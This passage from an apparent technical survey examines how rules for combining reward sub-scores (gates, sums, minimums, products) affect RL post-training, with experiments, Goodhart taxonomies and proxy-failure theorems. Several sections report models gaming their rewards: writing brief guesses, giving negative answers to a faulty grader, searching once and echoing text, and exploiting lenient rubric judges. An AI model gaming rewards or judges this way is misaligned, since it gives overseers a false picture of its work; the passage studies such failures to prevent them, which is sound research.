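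| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gate ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

With every combined reward except the gate, the 4B model learned to write only a guess of about nine tokens, with no working. The 1.7B model trained on the sum of the two scores was asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, and it replied with only "1". The gated model reached the correct answer, 4, in a few lines of working.

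The 4B model's pass@4 was still higher after training with these rewards than before. Its untrained responses averaged 497 tokens, close to the limit, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The rewards did damage compared with correctness-only training, which raised pass@4 further, to 0.634.

The gate made the 4B model's answers 44% shorter than correctness-only training did, but it lowered pass@4 by about 5 points. Single-attempt accuracy fell slightly more, from 50.3% to 43.8%. Short wrong answers rose from about 8% of responses to 37%, although the gate gives no reward for them. Rewarding short solutions seems to have made the model brief even on problems that it could not solve briefly. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered less. With values from 0.25 to 4, the 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

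The constrained version required at least half of all responses to be short. It raised the weight on brevity while the model missed this target and lowered it once the model met it. The weight fell to zero within about 20 steps of the model reaching the target, leaving correctness as the only reward, but accuracy did not recover. By then the model had probably stopped writing the longer solutions that training would have needed to reinforce. Li and colleagues constrained brevity, so their experiment does not test the effect of setting a minimum for correctness.

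Applying a curve to each score before adding them, as Wang and colleagues (2024) did, also made no difference. A pass-or-fail score has only two values, so applying the same curve to both scores only rescales the count of passes and leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. The 4B model's accuracy was 20.0% with the log-sigmoid curve and 20.7% with the plain average.

### Why the minimum failed too

The theorem does not cover the minimum, because the minimum gives no credit for brevity alone. When scores are 0 or 1, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean are equal, so the experiment tested all three.

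In the small mathematical model, guessing and solving have the same expected minimum, because each is both correct and short with probability $\eta$. Rewarding the minimum therefore removes the incentive to guess but doesn't create one to solve. Li and colleagues show that in similar cases, when two actions have identical rewards, training reinforces whichever was more common at the start.

The real models had a stronger incentive to guess. The untrained 4B model gave a correct answer in under 200 tokens only 0.3% of the time, while a model that always guesses does so about 20% of the time. Correctness-only training raised the 4B model's rate to only 11.8%, so guessing still earns more than careful solving unless the solutions also become much shorter. The minimum gives a correct solution of 250 tokens the same reward as a wrong one, so the model earns nothing for solving a problem correctly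 until its solution is also short enough.

Even the average minimum reached only 0.205 when the 4B model trained on the minimum, compared with 0.332 when it trained on the gate. This average equals the share of answers that are both correct and short. The gate gave the model credit for learning to solve problems, and more credit when it then shortened the solutions.

The minimum did better with two Llama models on an easier set of problems. Trained to answer in under 128 tokens, they kept an accuracy of roughly 55% to 62% by reasoning within the limit. They had solved 50% and 55% of the problems before training, so they probably had more short correct solutions to build on. The average also avoided a full collapse on the larger model. The gate reached 65.7% on the smaller model and 62.7% on the larger, a small lead over the better of the other ways to combine the scores. Training for correctness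 alone reached 76.6% on both.

### Negative answers and fast programs

In a second setting, Li and colleagues simulated a faulty grader that gives credit for any negative final answer, though the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. Training on the average made both Qwen models give negative answers almost every time, and pass@4 fell to 0.026 for the 1.7B model and 0.041 for the 4B model. The gate kept pass@4 at 0.494 and 0.632, about the same as correctness-only training. Under the minimum, the 1.7B model reached 0.387, but the 4B model fell to 0.051 and gave negative answers 76% of the time. On about 95% of the problems, the minimum is zero for every possible answer, so training did almost nothing to discourage negative answers.

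In the same setting, Li and colleagues also tried smaller weights on the negative-answer score, from 0.1 to 0.5. On the 1.7B model, lower weights delayed the collapse, but accuracy always ended at 2% or 3%, compared with 31% for the gate. On the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 was low enough to keep pass@4 at 0.616. The size of the weight has no effect in groups with no correct answer, and the larger model has fewer of these groups because it solves more problems.

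Their calculations with the small model show how much a safe weight depends on difficulty. When no answer can satisfy both scores and $\rho$ is 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight leads to solving. When $\rho$ is 0.3 and the policy starts by guessing 60% of the time, even an auxiliary weight one thousandth of the primary weight leads to guessing. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the auxiliary weight only has to be less than $\rho$ times the primary weight, so a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 would be safe on any problem that the model solves more than about 11% of the time. But the training runs without the division used equal weights, so they did not test this.

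The programming experiments used 3,741 training problems and 185 held-out ones. A program earned the primary score by passing all its tests and the auxiliary score by finishing within a time limit. Some correct programs can finish within 60 milliseconds, but none can finish within 3 milliseconds, because only a program that exits almost at once is that fast. The table gives pass@4.

| Training reward | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
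|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

With the 60-millisecond limit, the gate also reduced the average running time of the 4B model's programs from 486 to 434 milliseconds. The share of programs that were correct and faster than a human-written solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. Averaging the scores brought that share to 20.1%, so its main drawback was the loss of slower correct programs.

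The problem also occurred with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the faulty grader, training on the average matched correctness-only training for most of the run, so a developer who stopped early would have seen nothing wrong. Accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 71.1% with the gate.

The auxiliary scores in these experiments are all artificial and pass-or-fail, and two of them reward behaviour that a correct answer can rarely or never show. A score for style or tone would usually change by degrees, so the model might have more room to improve it without abandoning the task. The theorems cover one prompt and two pass-or-fail scores. The gate also needs a single primary score, and Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several scores deserve to be primary, as correctness and safety might.

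### A search agent trained on a linear reward

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a practitioner's account of the same problem with more realistic scores. The agent was a four-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its first reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

- F1, the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer
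- grounding, the overlap between the answer and the passages that the agent retrieved
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed commands.

At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions matched the reference exactly. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question. At step 1,302 training broke down, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

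Verma concludes that the agent earned the behavioural points without the harder work of answering correctly. The text describes an agent that searches a lot, but one search per question suggests a simpler strategy. An agent that searches once and repeats words from whatever it finds scores well on grounding and avoids both search penalties, even if it found the wrong passage.

The replacement reward was

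$$R = F_1 + F_1 \, \sigma(F_1) \times (\text{grounding} - \text{penalties}) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the terms in brackets keep their weights. The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for being well grounded. Verma prefers this smooth curve to a pass-or-fail gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. The better reason is that a partly correct answer still earns some credit for good searching.

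This gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that is going to fail can then search any number of times without penalty, and Verma reports elsewhere that agents without behavioural rewards do search excessively. A developer who wants to limit searching on every question can leave the search penalty outside the gate.

Verma credits the gate with stopping the reward hacking, but a later test suggests that other changes to the training also helped to prevent the earlier breakdown. In that test, an agent trained on the ungated sum performed worse but did not collapse. Another agent, trained on F1 alone, collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at around step 600. The size of the gate's benefit is also uncertain, because two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them.

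### Gates in other search agents

Two search agents use gates for opposite purposes. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) gives a bonus for each use of a tool such as search, up to 30 uses, to encourage the agent to keep searching when its first queries fail. It multiplies this bonus by the reward for a correct answer to stop the agent from piling up useless calls. *SlimSearcher* (2026) rewards fewer calls, measured against the most efficient attempt in the batch, and gives this reward only for correct answers so that the model does not learn to invent answers quickly.

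In *LexiHorizon*, a judge marks correctness in steps of 0.25, and the bonus adds at most 15% to the reward for correctness. A mostly correct answer, marked 0.75, earns 0.675 without the bonus and 0.776 with the full bonus, while a fully correct answer earns 0.9 without any bonus. Apart from the separate penalties for formatting and repetition, a more correct answer therefore always earns more than a less correct one among answers that earn any credit, and the bonus only separates answers with the same mark. Nong and colleagues attribute the agent's gains mainly to a longer context and better management of it, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of the gate itself.

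### All-or-nothing rewards

Some developers give credit only when a response meets every requirement. In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to solve mathematics problems in languages such as Thai and Japanese. A response earns 1 if its reasoning and answer are in the language of the question, its format is right and its answer is correct. Otherwise it earns 0.

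A gate that checked correctness first would give partial credit for a correct answer in English. That could be a problem because these models reason more easily in English. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on accuracy and format without rewarding language, the share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 6.0% to 3.3% on a test in ten languages.

The strict rule makes successes rare. Before training, the same model answered 23.8% of the test problems correctly in some language, but only 6.0% correctly in the right one. If every problem were equally hard, a GRPO group of eight answers would contain no success 11% of the time under a reward for accuracy alone, and 61% of the time if the language also had to be right. For Thai, where the model answered only 0.5% of the problems correctly in the right language, the figure would be 96%.

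Fan, Li and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, then add hints to the training prompts. Each hint is the opening part of a worked solution in the right language. The hints start out complete and shrink during training, and they stop sooner for languages where the model succeeds more often. With this method, 28.6% of the 7B model's responses were correct and in the right language, compared with 26.3% for GRPO with a language reward and no hints. The hints have to be withdrawn because a model can come to depend on them. In a pilot study, a model that always had hints earned more reward in training than one trained without them, but did worse on the test, which had no hints.

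## Proxy failure under each rule

A gate decides how sub-scores combine, so it cannot make up for a quality that nobody scored or for a score that is often wrong. A composite objective can fail in three ways:

- It can leave out a quality. If nobody scores whether a report admits its uncertainties, the assistant gains nothing by admitting them.
- It can measure a quality badly. A judge that counts citations without opening them gives full marks for invented ones.
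- It can combine sound sub-scores by the wrong rule, as when the models of Li and colleagues gave up solving problems and wrote short guesses.

Changing the formula can fix only the fault of combining scores by the wrong rule. Fixing the other two faults requires adding a score or improving an existing one, though the formula still affects how much harm they do.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

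$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') .$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse behavior higher.

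Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this condition very restrictive. The simplest version of the proof uses random mixes of policies. If two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, then under each reward any other policy is worth the same as some mix of those two. If the two rewards give different mixes, a mix halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable.

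Even the product and the geometric mean of the same sub-scores are a hackable pair, because they can rank agents differently when an agent's reports vary in quality.

A hackable pair means only that training could do harm. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict because it counts policies that training would never find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank doing so too low. A useful guarantee is possible for a narrower set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that maximises the repaired reward.

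### Qualities that nobody scored

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose proxy omits some of what a person values. Their main premises are:

- The state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ rises with every attribute.
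- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with each of $J$ attributes, where $J$ is smaller than $L$, and ignores the rest.
- The agent keeps changing the state until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

If the state converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute, and raise the proxy.

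The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

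No aggregation rule stops an agent from taking resources away from unscored attributes if it can use those resources to raise its reward. If the reward is the product of revenue and engagement, it rises when either one does. If the reward is the minimum of the two, both may need to rise, so the agent divides the freed resources between them. A veto on low diversity requires a diversity score.

The premise about resources matters because it may not always hold. Once sub-scores capped at 1 reach that limit, the agent gains nothing by taking more from the omitted qualities. Some qualities also improve together. If an assistant that checks its facts also notices what it doesn't know, training for correctness may improve its candour even if candour isn't scored.

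#### A philosopher's objection

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their proof requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the state impossible or very bad. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition does not explain proxy failure.

The condition is too weak, because the theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. In Neth's example, utility is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), neither can fall below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. Under the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, maximising happiness gives about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Total utility is then about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3) but a small gain for one that started at (2, 2). The condition is also too strong, since it rules out any utility function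 with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail for those functions too.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they started.

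This condition is a better one for a developer to check because it concerns the present system. The developer can consider whether any report with no candour, however accurate and well sourced, would be worse than the reports the assistant writes now. But the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it stipulates that the outcome the proxy favours is bad. The theorem adds that optimisation will reach that outcome. As Neth acknowledges, it does not establish how soon, and a training run may stop well before then.

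Changing the proxy during training could help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly trading the attribute the person currently cares about most against the one they care about least, with everything else fixed, leads to the best state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute, and that people use proxies because they can't. Stopping when things get worse requires less measurement, but it still needs some measure of the real goal. Neth adds that using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them helps only with qualities that at least one of them measures.

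#### Newer results on unscored qualities

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses similar premises to model how an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. The agent's weight on a scored quality is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward's weight, $w_i$ is the developer's, and $\lambda$ is the share of behaviour that the reward drives. Its weight on an unscored quality is only $(1-\lambda) w_i$.

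Suppose correctness and candour matter equally, only correctness is scored, and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and the other weights set to 1, the agent's weights are 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for candour. It puts about 4% of its effort into candour, while the best share is 50%. If the reward is non-linear, $r_i$ becomes the rate at which the reward rises with quality $i$. For an unscored quality, that rate is zero under every rule.

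Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation will cover a smaller share of an agent's qualities as it gains tools, because pairs of tools can fail in new ways. If each tool and each pair adds at least one quality, ten tools involve at least 55 qualities and twenty involve at least 210. Evaluators who can cover five qualities per tool would then cover at most 91% with ten tools and 48% with twenty. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a trivial interaction the same weight as a dangerous one. Wang and Huang also say that distortion grows without limit, but the proposition they cite shows only that some distortion exists.

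They also argue that one overall score for a whole run can't cover everything, because a single number gives feedback on only one dimension. Their own model undermines this argument, since its agent also maximises one number built from many scores. A single number can cover several qualities if it responds to each of them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures a proxy's incompleteness by how many bits of information it carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy brings about catastrophe. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, though, maximising a proxy with only a modest number of bits can make things better than they are now.

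### Errors in the scores

Suppose a report's true scores are 0.05 for correctness and 0.9 each for citation support and brevity. The table shows the effect of a judge scoring one of these 0.05 too high.

| Scores used | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.617 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Correctness read as 0.10 | 0.633 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| Brevity read as 0.95 | 0.633 | 0.043 | 0.05 |

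In a sum, an error of a given size changes the total by the same amount whichever score it affects. In a product, small percentage errors roughly add, so the same error doubles the total when it affects the lowest score and barely changes it otherwise. The doubled product is still far below report A's 0.216, so such errors matter most when every response in a GRPO group is poor and even small differences determine the advantages.

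A judge that accepts invented sources does more damage. It scores a report whose true scores are (0.9, 0, 0.9) as (0.9, 1, 0.9), which raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.93, the product from 0 to 0.81 and the minimum from 0 to 0.9. The product and the minimum can veto a report for a serious fault only if the judge detects the fault. They do better than the mean when a report has two serious faults. If the true scores are (0, 0, 1) and the judge scores one of the zeros as 1, the mean doubles to 0.67 while the product and the minimum stay at zero.

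Strict rules also magnify errors that make a good response score too low. If ten pass-or-fail checks each wrongly fail a good response 10% of the time, independently, the expected average of its scores is 0.9, but their product and minimum are zero 65% of the time. With graded scores, the minimum tends to be a score that error has made too low. If ten true scores are all 0.6 and the measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, the lowest measured score is about 0.45 on average.

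#### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a developer generates 100 reports and keeps the one with the highest sum of two reward-model scores, one for correctness and one for sourcing. True correctness and true sourcing vary independently across reports, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correctness model adds random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the sourcing model adds random error with a standard deviation of 3. All four quantities are normally distributed.

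The total has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning report scores 8.7 above an average one. Each component contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, so the winning report's true correctness and sourcing are each 0.72 above average, and error in the sourcing score makes up three-quarters of the lead.

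If the developer had chosen by the correctness score alone, the winner's true correctness would have been 1.77 above average, which is more than the combined gain of 1.45 from weighting both scores equally. The sourcing score is noisy but still contains some information, so the best choice is to give it a small weight. Multiplying each score by the share of its variance that isn't noise, 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for sourcing, gives a combined gain of 1.94.

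#### A rare output that exploits one score

With normally distributed noise, picking from more candidates keeps improving the result, although by less than the score indicates. If the score is exploitable, picking from more candidates can make the result worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
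|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.64** |

The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks useful in an ordinary sample, but it gives the rare third output the highest score.

Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because a product with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.49, 0.45 and 0.58, which ranks the outputs in the same order as the sum. The minimum is worse. It gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which ranks the best output last. Both the product and the minimum lower a good output's score for lacking something that nobody wants.

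The next table gives the average acceptability of the output that wins when a developer generates several and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Outputs generated | Sum or product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | **0.84** | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Under the sum, a little selection helps because it removes the second output. More selection hurts because the third becomes likely to appear.

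#### How extreme the errors can be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of stricter selection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern: as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation first becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the error and the goal are not independent.

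In a weighted sum, the error in the total is the weighted sum of the separate errors. If those errors are independent, the sub-score whose error has the heaviest tail determines the tail of the total error. Giving that sub-score a smaller positive weight only raises the error size at which it starts to dominate. Capping each score, or flattening it at the top as Wang and colleagues (2024) did, removes very large positive errors but not frequent moderate ones. The exploitable score in the three-output example, for instance, never exceeds 1.

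A sub-score can also accurately measure something that is only a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate stage or go on to the goal. The proxy reward is $M$ at the goal, but getting there commits the agent to a long wait before it can collect any more reward. If the proxy reward is $M/20$ per step at the intermediate stage, the agent collects more by staying there whenever the full cycle takes over 20 steps. A small bonus for each search or citation could have the same effect if an agent can collect it repeatedly without finishing the report.

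### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures by cause.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when choosing the highest score selects for noise as well as quality, as in the choice among 100 reports. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because a developer who knows how noisy each score is can correct for it, as with the weights of 0.5 and 0.1.

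*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The three-output example and the recommender are both cases of this. In the recommender, revenue was worth pursuing until it reduced everything else too much. Using the wrong rule can also be a case. For small changes around a report that scores 0.6 on everything, a sum and a product give the three sub-scores the same relative weights. A developer who tested a sum on such reports would find nothing wrong, but training would then move towards reports where the two rules disagree.

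*Causal* Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, even though the two were previously correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Multiplying length by other scores does not correct this mistake.

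*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. For example, a website owner might write pages to satisfy an assistant's citation judge. A rule that requires several scores to be high makes this harder only if the owner can't satisfy them all with the same trick.

Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric and say that several metrics follow similar dynamics. A composite objective becomes a single metric once the rule has combined its parts, so all four kinds of proxy failure apply to it.

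### Uncertainty about what is wanted

The developer may also not know which goal is right. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that maximising a sum of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, is often reasonable even when the result looks one-sided. In his example, a robot earns 1 for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares, but it never learns which is correct. If the left square has a 50.1% chance of being correct, the robot does best by staying there for ever, since moving back and forth wastes turns. A supporter of either goal would have accepted this plan before knowing which square would be slightly more likely.

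Splitting the time between the squares becomes better if the goals have diminishing returns. Suppose the value of each goal is the square root of the number of turns spent on its square. Staying on the left for 100 turns then has an expected value of 5.01, while spending 50 turns on each square is worth 7.07 whichever goal is right, ignoring the time spent moving. The agent is still maximizing a probability-weighted sum. Armstrong thinks that people fear Goodhart effects partly because they know their values have diminishing returns and see the AI using linear ones. He also requires the true goal to be among the candidates with a fair probability, and the candidates to have comparable scales so that the agent doesn't put its effort into whichever is easiest to raise.

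Commenters questioned how practical this is. One pointed out that the rate of diminishing returns is hard to infer, and that the goals whose returns diminish most slowly will probably dominate an average over many possible rates. Another noted that the argument assumes the agent can't learn more about the true goal. If it can, continuing to learn is almost always better than settling on the most likely goal or the average one.

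Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* compares the probability-weighted sum with the more cautious rule of maximising the lowest value across the possible goals. If exactly one of ten conditions is essential and nobody knows which, breaking one has a 10% chance of destroying everything of value. The weighted sum counts this as a 10% loss. An agent that maximises the minimum treats it as a total loss, so it rejects risks that may be worth taking. If one condition is already broken, that agent will give up an unlimited amount of value for a tiny chance of restoring that condition.

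Armstrong argues that any good reason for using a minimum is also information about the goals, so a developer can put that information into the weighted sum and still make trade-offs. He admits that people may be bad at doing this in practice, in which case the minimum could be safer. Neither rule helps if a variable is missing. For example, no function of economic output and human survival alone will make an AI promote happiness.

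The strongest reply in the comments describes a driver who has to cross ground where an enemy has laid a limited number of mines. The enemy placed them to do the most harm, so treating their positions as random would be a mistake. The driver has to consider the worst arrangement and then choose a route, perhaps partly at random, which looks much more like using a minimum.

Training may resemble this case more than the robot's. Even if the model isn't hostile, training reinforces whatever responses the judge overrates, so the judge's errors become more common than they were in the sample used to check it. Weights based on that sample's error rates are then too optimistic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the cautious approach and trains a policy against a worst-case reward. It proves that its max-min algorithm converges, up to errors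 in estimating how often the policy visits each situation. Such a guarantee covers only the set of rewards from which the worst case is chosen, so the developer still has to make that set wide enough to include what people want.

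## Checking a composite objective against independent measures

Training raises a composite score whether or not the objective is good, so a rising score shows only that the optimiser works. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, for instance, the model with the higher average across three sub-scores got far fewer answers right.

Combining the same sub-scores with a different rule isn't an independent check. It can reveal a fall in one sub-score that the first rule hid, but it still misses qualities that nobody scored and mistakes by the judge, such as accepting invented sources.

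### What makes a measure independent

An *independent measure* assesses the intended goal and has not been used to train or select the agent. It must also differ from the composite objective in its criteria, its data or its judge, and each difference exposes a different fault. Testing on new questions shows whether an improvement extends beyond the training prompts, but the original judge will repeat its mistakes on them. Having a new judge apply the original checklist exposes those mistakes, but not what the checklist omits. New criteria expose only the omissions that their writers thought of.

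Using a measure to choose among finished models optimises for that measure. For example, a developer who trains ten versions of the assistant and keeps the one readers like best has optimised for those readers' opinions.

The table ranks the main kinds of measure from the least to the most revealing.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | Qualities that the training checklist omits | Qualities that nobody wrote down |
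| A separately trained evaluator that sees no checklist | Mistakes by the training judge, and faults that nobody listed | Mistakes that most models share |
| Blind comparison by people | Faults that models overlook | Faults that readers can't see, such as a plausible invented source |
| Real outcomes, such as corrections that readers later had to make | Whether the report served its purpose | Rare harms, and effects with several possible causes |

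The ranking is only a rough guide. Held-out physician criteria exposed the collapse in the ProRubric experiments, which a hurried reader might have missed. People can also reward appearances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Proxy rewards and a gold standard

That paper, from OpenAI in 2022, measured how far one can optimise a proxy before quality falls. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ responses,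 and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from their starting values. With the starting gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) .$$

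The gold score starts to fall sooner when $\beta$ is larger. Under the first formula, it peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where either point is. The researchers chose the first formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

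Larger proxies and more training data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and finds that the gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, moving the model further brings no more gain and risks making the model worse. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\ln M$ and so raises the best attainable gain by only about 41%. The derivation treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution, a strong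 simplification, but the formula fitted the experiments closely.

### Separating a judge's mistakes from a checklist's omissions

A falling gold score doesn't show what went wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two causes by first changing the judge and then removing the checklist. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same checklists. The researchers then counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three models rejected.

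| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| HealthBench score after medical training | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

An accuracy check on the untrained model's answers would have made the weak judge look tolerable. But the rising share of rejected credits may exaggerate how much the model learned to exploit the judge. Once real improvement stops, most new credits come from random changes in the judge's verdicts, and many of those credits will be wrong. The drop on HealthBench is stronger evidence because it shows a loss on criteria the model had not trained on.

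The most common mistake, which accounted for about a third of the rejected credits, was passing a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

With the strong judge, the remaining problem was the checklist. Judges who saw no checklist rated the trained medical model 1.07 points higher than the untrained one for completeness, on a seven-point scale. They rated it 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. HealthBench scores did not show this decline, probably because about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's checklists also rewards including things. A benchmark can therefore share the training objective's main fault even if its authors and questions are different.

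The researchers also propose a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and a program compares how probable those answers are with and without the checklist. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the checklist's requirements unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training score showed no problem. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking even though judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model. The method can therefore help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot establish whether the checklist is good. Each setup had only one training run.

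### Adding a sub-score that made things worse

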